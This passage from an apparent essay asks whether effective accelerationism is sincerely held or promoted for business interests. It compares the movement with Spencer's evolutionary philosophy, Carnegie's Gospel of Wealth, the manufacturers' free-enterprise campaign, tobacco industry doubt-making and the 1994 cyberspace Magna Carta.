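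According to the summary, he also complained that diversity programmes and immigration had together shut out talented Americans for 50 years. Limits on skilled immigration would make engineers scarcer and more expensive for his own companies, so here he may have held a view that was bad for business. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that he had made similar complaints, and attacked leading universities, in a private group chat. The messages are some evidence that he was sincere, although the chat included administration officials he might have wanted to please. Acceleration would favour hiring the best engineers from anywhere, so the messages are not evidence that he believes in it.

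404 Media called the result of effective accelerationists' alliance with Trump a "decel president". Techmeme's summary of the article, *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*, gives the tariffs and a brain drain as the main examples. In October 2023, a year before the election, Fortune (2023) quoted a similar warning from the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein. He wrote that this politics, which he called "reactionary futurism", was "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", because its contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth.

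A defender of Andreessen could answer that tariffs were worth accepting to get lighter regulation of AI. That is a reasonable trade for someone who thinks AI matters far more than anything else in the economy. This defense would be easier to believe if Andreessen had said plainly that the tariffs were a mistake and explained why he was putting up with them.

### People who broke away

Elon Musk was the most prominent technology leader to break with the Trump administration. In June 2025, just after leaving his government post, he attacked Trump's budget bill and predicted that the tariffs would cause a recession. Tesla's shares fell by 14% on the day the quarrel became personal. The break cost Musk money, but he is a poor example of an accelerationist acting on principle. Although 404 Media grouped him with e/acc, he had never adopted the label and had long supported some regulation of AI.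 He also had a business reason to oppose the bill, which ended tax credits for buyers of electric cars. He and Trump later reconciled.

Anyone can start a rival version of e/acc, so leaving the movement is easy. Leaving is also hard to recognise, because someone who dislikes the movement's politics can rename his position without renouncing anything. Vitalik Buterin, for example, proposed d/acc as an alternative and did not present himself as a former insider explaining what had gone wrong.

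The case that Molly White, Ali Breland and 404 Media make against e/acc depends on public statements and investments, not on testimony from people who left the movement. Such testimony would be valuable, especially from anyone who had heard promoters say one thing in public and another in private, but it is unclear whether anyone like that exists. It is also unclear whether many adherents lost money or work by staying loyal.

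### Alliance for the Future and paid promotion

Alliance for the Future, a non-profit founded in Washington in 2024, is the clearest link between e/acc's founders and organised lobbying. Its *About Us* page says that its members "banded together to oppose the escalating panic around AI", and lists Verdon on its board. The chairman, Perry Metzger, ran an AI start-up that had not yet revealed its product, and the third board member, Jon Askonas, is a professor of politics. At least two of the three therefore had a financial stake in AI.

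Brian Chau, the group's first director, who has since left, kept some distance from e/acc. At the launch, he said the movement had views on the meaning of life, whereas he and his organisation were more practical. This approach would have appealed to investors who wanted e/acc's policies without its cosmology, but also to any lobbyist who had to talk to legislators.

The group campaigned against SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* reported that its appeal to supporters made several false claims, including that the bill could put developers in jail for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". An early version did require developers to certify some facts under penalty of perjury, but this would have punished them for lying to a regulator, not for doing research. Such exaggeration shows that the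 group wanted to win, but not that its members disbelieved their main argument, since sincere campaigners exaggerate too.

The group's funders are unknown. Its website names none, and American law lets non-profits of its type keep their donors' names from the public. Verdon, an e/acc founder, sits on the board, but his seat doesn't show where the money came from. The group would look more like a business lobby if most of its money came from AI investors, while funding from many small donors would be evidence of popular support.

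The AI industry pays to promote its policies. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal regulation in place of state laws. Build American AI is another non-profit that need not name its donors. But its advertisements promote a policy that many companies want, and they are not evidence that anyone paid people to spread e/acc.

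Paid accounts would be hard to spot. 404 Media's Emanuel Maiberg reported that a16z had funded a start-up that sells thousands of "synthetic influencers", fake personalities that clients can use to manipulate social media. The report shows that a16z was willing to back such a business, but it does not connect the fake accounts with e/acc. Proving a connection would take contracts, payment records or an admission by someone who was paid.

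The strongest proof of cynicism would be an internal document in which promoters admitted they did not believe their own message. Historians of the tobacco industry have something close, a 1969 memo in which an executive wrote "Doubt is our product". Critics of e/acc have published nothing comparable, but this is only weak evidence that its promoters are sincere. Many of the tobacco papers became public through lawsuits decades after they were written, whereas e/acc is four years old and has no formal organisation that would keep records.

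## Comparison with earlier ideologies that favoured business

Historians can rarely read what the promoters of a convenient doctrine said to one another, though the tobacco companies are an exception. They usually have to rely on public evidence about who wrote the ideas, who paid to spread them and how the promoters behaved. We can use the same kinds of evidence to compare e/acc with four older doctrines and campaigns that suited business. The oldest is also the most like e/acc in content, because its author derived free markets from the physics of his day.

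### Spencer's physics of progress

Herbert Spencer was an English railway engineer who became a philosopher. In 1860 he began a series of books meant to explain everything from the solar system to government by the same few laws. Readers subscribed at half a crown an instalment.

In *First Principles* (1862), Spencer started from the principle that the total amount of force in the universe never changes. He called this the persistence of force, and it was his version of the conservation of energy. He argued that nothing uniform can stay uniform, because different forces act on its different parts. The surface of a hot planet, for example, cools before the inside does. Each new difference then causes more, since unlike parts respond differently to the same force. He concluded that matter becomes more varied and more organised, first in planets, then in living things and finally in societies.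 But every movement also meets resistance, which gradually uses it up, so every process must end in a balance of opposing forces, which Spencer called "equilibration".

Spencer found the same balance in markets. When demand for a product rises, workers in that trade earn more for the same effort, and others join them until wages fall back. Prices swing around a level that matches supply to demand, and the swings get smaller as railways and telegraphs spread. Adam Smith had described much of this without physics, but Spencer took the physics literally. He wrote that a price measures a set of forces, and that the balance between people's feelings and their circumstances is "as truly physical as the rest".

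Spencer thought politics was heading the same way. He treated conservatives and reformers as opposing forces and believed the swings between them were also getting smaller. Eventually, nobody would want anything that interfered with other people's freedom, and society would impose only the restraints that people accepted willingly. One step towards this was "the reciprocal removal of political restrictions". He concluded that evolution could end only in "the greatest perfection and the most complete happiness". He also expected "superior races" to supplant "inferior" ones along the way.

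The conservation of energy cannot support all this. The Gifford lecture *Mr. Spencer's Interpretation of Evolution* called the principle obviously insufficient on its own. For example, a litre of water at 80°C mixed with a litre at 20°C soon becomes two litres at 50°C. The total energy stays the same, but it would also stay the same if the mixed water separated into hot and cold, so the principle does not determine the direction of change. The water has also gone from varied to uniform, the reverse of what Spencer thought must happen. E/acc's founders chose more suitable physics, since the work they cite distinguishes a process from its reversal, but they made a similar leap from claims about molecules to claims about markets.

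Spencer and the founders also reached opposite conclusions about growth. Spencer expected population and industry to settle into what John Stuart Mill called "the stationary state". In the very long run, he expected the cooling of the sun to end in "omnipresent death", although he speculated that colliding stars might start the process again. The founders want civilisation to keep using more energy and spread beyond the Earth. Both drew their conclusions from the physics of energy, so the physics probably does not settle the question.

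### Fiske brings it to America

Spencer had energetic promoters in the United States. Edward Youmans, who founded the magazine *Popular Science Monthly*, told Americans in *Herbert Spencer and the Doctrine of Evolution* that Spencer's theory of evolution had come before Darwin's and explained more. John Fiske lectured at Harvard in 1869 and 1871 and turned the lectures into *Outlines of Cosmic Philosophy* (1874), which had reached its eighteenth edition by 1898.

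In *Cosmic Philosophy*, Fiske proposed a "Law of Progress" under which societies, like living things, adapt to their surroundings and become more varied and more closely connected. But he thought the members of a society gain independence as it becomes more complex, while the parts of an animal lose it. Because only the members of a society are conscious, he argued, the society exists for their sake. This is a good objection to e/acc's founders, who talk about companies and states as "meta-organisms", as if the growth of the larger organism were valuable in itself.

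Fiske quoted Spencer's view that progress is "not an accident, but a necessity", and his forecast that government would shrink to "the smallest amount possible". Fiske also argued against central control. The French philosopher Auguste Comte had wanted a high priest to choose one research problem at a time for all scientists to work on. Fiske replied that under this system Darwin would have had to stop his research, and chemists would never have learned to identify elements by their light. E/acc's founders make much the same argument about regulators and variety.

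Fiske's view of speed, however, conflicts with theirs. He thought civilisation was "a slow growth", and that nobody could force its final result "prematurely". He was criticising people who wanted to redesign society, but the point applies equally to people who want to accelerate it. Someone who believes that progress follows a law of nature at its own pace can simply wait for it. Fiske also wanted fewer and better laws, and hoped that the study of society would help legislators write them.

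Nothing in Fiske's career suggests that he was working for industry. When the book appeared, he was an assistant librarian at Harvard. BiblicalTraining's *John Fiske* describes him as a populariser who replaced the Calvinism of his youth with evolution, and quotes him as saying that "Evolution is God's way of doing things". That message probably did more for the theory's reputation among churchgoing Americans than the theory's conclusions about government.

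### Carnegie and the duty to give

The steel manufacturer Andrew Carnegie was a friend of Spencer's and addressed him as "My Dear Master". Carnegie's essay "Wealth", published in the North American Review in June 1889 and later known as *The Gospel of Wealth*, argued that competition had brought great material progress, and that a labourer now had more comforts than a landlord had a few generations earlier. Carnegie wrote that competition was sometimes hard on individuals but good for the race, because it ensured "the survival of the fittest in every department". He concluded that Americans had to accept great inequality and the concentration of business in a few hands.

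He also argued that resisting the law of competition was pointless: "It is here; we cannot evade it." E/acc's early manifesto later made a similar claim, that the engine of technocapitalism cannot be stopped. He also inferred from the enormous rewards for managerial talent that it must be rare. Verdon similarly defends billionaires as proven investors. Both arguments share a weakness, since a large income can also come from luck, inheritance or a monopoly.

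The essay's argument up to this point suited Carnegie's interests as an owner of steel mills, but he then asked what the rich should do with their money. He thought large inheritances harmed children, and that a man who left his fortune to charity at death deserved little credit, because he could not have taken it with him. In the ending reprinted in *The Gospel According to Andrew*, he wrote, "The man who dies thus rich dies disgraced." He thought the rich should live modestly, provide moderately for their families and give the rest away while alive, as trustees for the poor.

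He also praised heavy taxes on large estates, with rates that rose with their size, and suggested that the state might take half of a millionaire's fortune. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, by contrast, turned to Trump after Biden proposed a new tax on very large fortunes.

Carnegie largely did what he recommended, giving away about $350 million, most of his fortune. This sacrifice is better evidence of belief than anything an e/acc investor could provide by following e/acc, which does not require giving money away. Verdon calls charity a waste, and Andreessen says that innovation in a market is already philanthropic. Carnegie had similar premises about competition but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what its winners owe.

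But even if his generosity was sincere, Carnegie's interests may still have influenced the rest of the essay. He argued that a large sum spent on a public institution does more good than the same sum paid out in wages, because workers would waste much of it "in the indulgence of appetite", a belief that suited him as an employer. Milestone Documents' *Andrew Carnegie* says that he cut wages whenever possible, and that dangerous conditions in his mills killed and maimed hundreds of workers. When he gave New Castle, Pennsylvania, a library, local trade unionists protested that the "sweat and blood of thousands of workers" had paid for it.

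### The dispute over social Darwinism

Richard Hofstadter's *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944) made the best-known case that social Darwinism served industrialists. He thought such ideas spread more because of their "suitability to the intellectual needs and preconceptions of social interests" than because they were true or logical. This resembles the charge that e/acc spread because it suited investors.

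This is also the kind of explanation that Jon Elster distrusted. A theory may benefit businessmen, but to show that the benefit explains its success, a historian has to find businessmen using it or helping to spread it. The National Association of Scholars' *Capitalism and Western Civilization* reports that the historian Irvin Wyllie looked for such businessmen and presented his conclusion in 1959. He concluded that most nineteenth-century businessmen credited success to good character and defended free enterprise with the ideas of Adam Smith, rather than arguing from the survival of the fittest.

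Robert Bannister went further, arguing in "Social Darwinism: Science and Myth" (1979) that the doctrine was largely an invention of its critics. Reformers accused their opponents of applying the law of the jungle to society, and later historians treated the accusation as an accurate description. The history of the term supports him. Hodgson, in *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*, searched large databases and found that scholars rarely used the term before the 1940s, and then usually to describe racists or imperialists. No one in this early literature called Spencer a social Darwinist. Leonard (2009), in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism*, also credits Hofstadter's book with making the term common.

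A businessman could have used the idea without naming it. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook chapter, says that most of the great industrialists probably never read the theory, but that its catchphrases "peppered the rhetoric of business". Wyllie's evidence is stronger against the claim that businessmen got their opinions from the theory than against the claim that they occasionally borrowed a phrase from it.

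Spencer's ideas might also have helped business by persuading judges. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers' working hours. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that the constitution "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", referring to one of Spencer's earlier books. But the majority's opinion did not cite Spencer, so the remark is evidence only of what Holmes suspected had persuaded his colleagues.

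The historian John White (1979), in *Andrew Carnegie and Herbert Spencer*, calls Carnegie an "atypical" spokesman for American business and describes his belief in evolution as "instinctive rather than intellectual", the product of natural optimism more than study. On that account, Carnegie found in Spencer a grand statement of what he already felt, rather than the source of his politics. Macmillan's *Social Darwinism, Laissez-Faire, and the Supreme Court* adds that Carnegie's advice to give wealth away was widely praised but persuaded few people. Spencer was also an unreliable ally of industry. According to White, he was highly critical of American competition, monopolies and materialism, and told his hosts at a New York dinner in his honour that they worked too hard.

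The dispute suggests that critics of e/acc could overestimate how much its cosmic language matters to the technology industry, because that language is vivid and easy to quote. Andreessen argues mainly from economics, and most of the money spent opposing AI regulation is justified with ordinary arguments about jobs, China and red tape. The founders' notes on thermodynamics may therefore be a poor guide to why investors oppose regulation.

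### The manufacturers' campaign for free enterprise

Business undoubtedly used the idea of free enterprise, which the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), founded in 1895, promoted for decades. *The Big Myth*, a history by Oreskes and Erik Conway (Oreskes, 2023), calls NAM's central claim the "indivisibility thesis". It held that economic and political freedom cannot exist apart, so a government that regulates business also endangers free speech and elections. NAM spoke of a "tripod of freedom" that would fall if it lost any leg. Early in the twentieth century, its members used the thesis to oppose the federal income tax, compensation for injured workers and limits on child labour.

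The Depression made it harder to argue for business. Many voters blamed business for the collapse, and Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal brought new rules on banks, wages and trade unions. Tedlow's *The National Association of Manufacturers and Public Relations during the New Deal* describes how the association took up public relations and helped make it a permanent part of corporate life. Its yearly spending on this work rose from about $36,000 in 1934 to about $793,000 in 1937, or roughly $18 million in today's money. Large manufacturers such as Du Pont and General Motors supplied much of the money.

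The money paid for billboards, films, newspaper columns and school materials. It also paid for "The American Family Robinson", a radio serial in which a sensible small-town newspaper editor dealt with foolish schemes for reforming the economy. Stations received the recordings free, and listeners could easily have taken the programme for ordinary entertainment. *The Big Myth* also describes how the message spread to churches and universities.

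The electricity companies had done something similar in the 1920s to discourage public ownership of power. According to DeSmog's *How the Electric Utilities Industry Created One of the ‘Largest’ Propaganda Campaigns* (2023), Oreskes and Conway think the companies' trade association pioneered the strategy of insisting that its claims were true "regardless of the facts". A company can do this without knowing that its claims are false, since if it tells its publicists to defend private power whatever the evidence, it may never find out whether the claims are true.

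The manufacturers' own record gives some reason to doubt their devotion to free markets. They founded their association partly to expand foreign trade, and it supported protective tariffs in its early years. William McKinley, the champion of high tariffs, spoke at its first convention. A tariff is a large government intervention in favour of manufacturers. But the radio serial came forty years after that convention, and the businessmen of the 1930s may have held different views from the founders. Many of those who paid for the campaign probably did believe that Roosevelt was leading the country towards dictatorship.

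The campaign mostly failed in the short run. Congress gave workers a legal right to organise in 1935, and Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states in 1936. According to Harvard Gazette (2023), the book makes a much larger claim, that a long propaganda campaign by wealthy industrialists led Americans from distrusting big business at the start of the twentieth century to seeing the government in Washington as the problem by the 1980s and 1990s.

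Economists have good grounds for questioning this. Voters had other reasons to lose faith in government, including high inflation and unemployment in the 1970s, the Vietnam War and Watergate. Some deregulation also had support from people who had not been hired by industrialists. Senator Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, campaigned to free airlines from price controls, and the economist Alfred Kahn carried it out under President Carter, against the wishes of most of the large airlines. They had evidence that fares were lower on routes within California and Texas, which federal regulators did not control. The source of a campaign's money also doesn't show that the economics it promotes is wrong. Measuring how much the campaign changed opinion would require comparing people who heard a lot of it with similar people who heard little.

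The campaign provides one clear case of business selecting an idea that someone else had sincerely worked out. Friedrich Hayek wrote "The Road to Serfdom" in wartime Britain, without any request from American manufacturers. After it appeared in 1944, Reader's Digest published a condensed version, and Look magazine turned it into cartoons, which General Motors reprinted. The cartoons show well-meaning planners preparing the way for a dictator, and leave out the kinds of regulation that Hayek accepted. The shortened book reached far more people than the original and suited employers better. E/acc may have lost its post-humanism in a similar way in Andreessen's manifesto, although he rewrote the doctrine himself instead of relying on a company to shorten it.

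### What the tobacco companies knew

Free enterprise is a broad political idea, and a manufacturer can believe in it whatever the evidence about a particular law. Cigarette makers had to deny the much more specific claim that smoking causes disease. On 14 December 1953 the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* describes how the popular press had begun to report evidence for the claim, and how the companies agreed to fight it together through public relations. Three weeks later they published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying they believed their products did not injure health and promising to pay for research.

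The meeting proves that the companies coordinated their message, but not that they were lying. A cigarette executive in 1953 could have sincerely thought the evidence was weak, and he had a strong incentive to think so. The argument that the companies were cynical depends on what they learned afterwards.

Some of the evidence against cigarettes came from the tobacco companies' own laboratories. Richard Kluger, a historian of the industry, quotes a Philip Morris memorandum of 15 November 1961 in which the scientist Helmut Wakeham told the company's research committee that his staff had confirmed at least traces of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. This did not show how many smokers would get cancer, but it gave the company reason for concern.

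The most famous document is less conclusive by itself. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes more of the 1969 Brown & Williamson paper that calls doubt "our product". Its writer wanted to create a public controversy to compete with the "body of fact" in people's minds. But he added that a controversy would give the company a chance to present "the real facts about smoking and health". Someone who thought cigarettes were harmless could have written that. The paper proves that the company meant to manufacture doubt to protect its sales. That is enough to support a charge of marketing, but other papers are needed to show what the company knew.

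They do so most clearly for nicotine. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) examined papers from Brown & Williamson and its parent company and found that their employees had researched the drug's effects from 1962 to 1984. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the company's chief executive told Congress under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive. He was a different man from the lawyer, and he may have persuaded himself of this despite the company's files. But the company could hardly claim ignorance of a drug it had studied for two decades.

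The companies also influenced the research they paid for. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) looked at how their lawyers helped choose scientific projects. Unlike scientists, who normally choose projects for what they might discover, lawyers have to think about how the results will look in court.

The tobacco industry later changed its message to suit its audience. Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) quotes the historian Robert Proctor as saying that the industry had spent half a century obscuring the link between smoking and cancer. When sick smokers sued, it argued that everyone had always known about the danger, so they had only themselves to blame. One sincere belief is very unlikely to have produced both messages.

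A charge of cynicism against e/acc would need the same kind of evidence: a definite claim, private knowledge that it was false, and public statements that repeated it anyway. The scale of the tobacco evidence is also hard to match. The UCSF Industry Documents Library holds 14 million of the companies' documents, most of which they released because courts or legal settlements required it.

A complete archive of e/acc might still be less decisive, because much of what its leaders say is a forecast or a value judgement. Nobody can test whether AI will go well in 2035 the way a chemist can test smoke for carcinogens. An investor who says that slowing AI will cause deaths could be wrong without lying. The most damaging documents would probably be private estimates, such as a memo in which an investor put the risk of catastrophe at 20% while publicly calling the fear of it absurd, and safety tests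 that a company had hidden while telling legislators there was nothing to regulate.

### A Magna Carta for cyberspace

In 1994 few Americans had used the internet, and Congress was preparing to rewrite the law on telephones and television. That August, the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *Cyberspace and the American Dream*, a manifesto by four well-known writers on technology and policy. Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994) began by announcing that the central event of the twentieth century was "the overthrow of matter". They argued that the main source of wealth had been land in the age of farming, then labour and machines in the age of industry, and would be information in the coming "Third Wave".

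"Cyberspace and the American Dream" (1994) presented the shift from an industrial economy to a knowledge economy as a stage of history that had already begun, and concluded that governments should help it along. The edition in the Progress and Freedom Foundation's Future Insight series called for "repealing Second Wave laws" and told political leaders to "facilitate, hasten, and explain the transition". This position is very close to accelerationism. The largest difference is that the paper expected physical resources to become less important, while e/acc's founders measure civilisation by the energy it uses. AI companies now compete for chips, land and electricity, so physical resources have not lost as much importance as the paper predicted.

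Some of their proposals had obvious commercial value. Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet quotes their warning against forcing telephone and cable companies to build "duplicative networks". They thought that if Washington insisted on that kind of competition, other rich countries would get interactive television and data services first. They also wanted clear private property rights in software and the radio spectrum.

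A note in the magazine version of *A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (1994) names the Progress and Freedom Foundation as the sponsor. Jeffrey Eisenach had founded the organisation in 1993 with George Keyworth, who co-wrote the manifesto. It was close to Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House in January 1995. Its corporate donors before it closed in 2010 included AT&T, Comcast and Microsoft, and telephone and cable companies could expect to gain from several of the manifesto's proposals. But the donor list covers the foundation's whole existence, so it does not show who paid for the manifesto in 1994 or whether any donor asked for a particular passage.

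Critics raised the question at once. Moore (1995), in *Cyberspace Inc and the Robber Baron Age*, alleged that the manifesto had "concealed" promoters as well as the ones it named. Richard Moore made a better point about the text itself, which the mailing-list post *PFF's Magna Carta and the new netserfs* (1995) reproduces. The manifesto had called governments the last great redoubt of bureaucratic power, and he noted that corporations "manage to escape notice here". E/acc's founders overlook companies in the same way.

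Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two academics in London, named this outlook in their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology". They described it as a mixture of hippie ideals of personal freedom and an entrepreneur's faith in markets. People drawn to either could agree that new technology would make government unnecessary. Barbrook and Cameron argued that people could believe this only by forgetting how much public money had gone into computers and the internet, and by ignoring people too poor to take part.

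The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave the manifesto's supporters some of what they wanted. It let local telephone, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets and relaxed the limits on owning radio stations. But it also made local telephone companies share their networks with new rivals, and in most cases stopped a telephone company from buying the cable company in its own area. On rival networks, therefore, Congress came closer to the policy the manifesto had warned against. The act also included new rules against indecency online, which internet libertarians hated and the Supreme Court mostly struck down a year later.

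The bill passed with large majorities from both parties after years of lobbying by every branch of the industry. Congress would very probably have passed something like it without the manifesto. AI deregulation since 2024 has been similar, in that accelerationists liked the policies but the government had many other reasons to adopt them.

At least two of the authors held their views well before the foundation existed. Alvin Toffler described the three waves in a bestselling book in 1980, and George Gilder opened his 1989 book "Microcosm" with the sentence about the overthrow of matter. Gilder later sold a newsletter that recommended technology shares, so he profited from other people's optimism. But he also bought such shares himself and lost most of his money when telecommunications companies collapsed in the early 2000s, so he plainly believed what he was selling.

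### The cases side by side

Business interests backed these ideas at different stages. The cigarette companies decided what they needed the public to think and then hired people to say it. The manufacturers did much the same, although they also borrowed from writers like Hayek, who held their views without prompting. Spencer, Fiske, Toffler and Gilder had worked out their ideas before any large business interest took them up. On present evidence, e/acc's ideas also came before business backing, although one of its founders was starting a chip company at almost the same time. Andreessen's part is harder to place, because he wrote down the ideas, published them through his firm and owned shares that might benefit from them.

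| Case | Who wrote the ideas | Who paid to spread them | What they presented as natural | Policy it served | Did the promoters believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer's evolution, from 1862 | Spencer; Fiske and Carnegie adapted them | Mainly readers and subscribers | Progress, competition and shrinking government | Few limits on business; for Carnegie, also high taxes on estates | Yes; Carnegie gave away most of his fortune |
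| Manufacturers' campaign, from the 1930s | Publicists and trade associations, who also borrowed from economists | Large manufacturers | The link between free markets and political freedom | Opposition to the New Deal and trade unions | Many probably did, but their early support for tariffs counts against it |
| Tobacco, from 1953 | Public relations advisers, lawyers and company staff | Cigarette companies | Little; they claimed that the science was unsettled | No limits on cigarettes and no liability for harm | No, on the central claims; internal papers contradict the public denials |
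| "Magna Carta", 1994 | Dyson, Gilder, Keyworth and Toffler | A think tank with corporate donors | A new stage of history based on information | Lighter rules for telephone, cable and internet companies | At least Gilder and Toffler did; the donors' beliefs are unknown |
| E/acc, from 2022 | Verdon, bayeslord and friends; later Andreessen | Nobody known at first; a16z published Andreessen's manifesto | Growth in energy use, intelligence and markets | Few limits on AI | Good evidence for the founders, mixed evidence for Andreessen |
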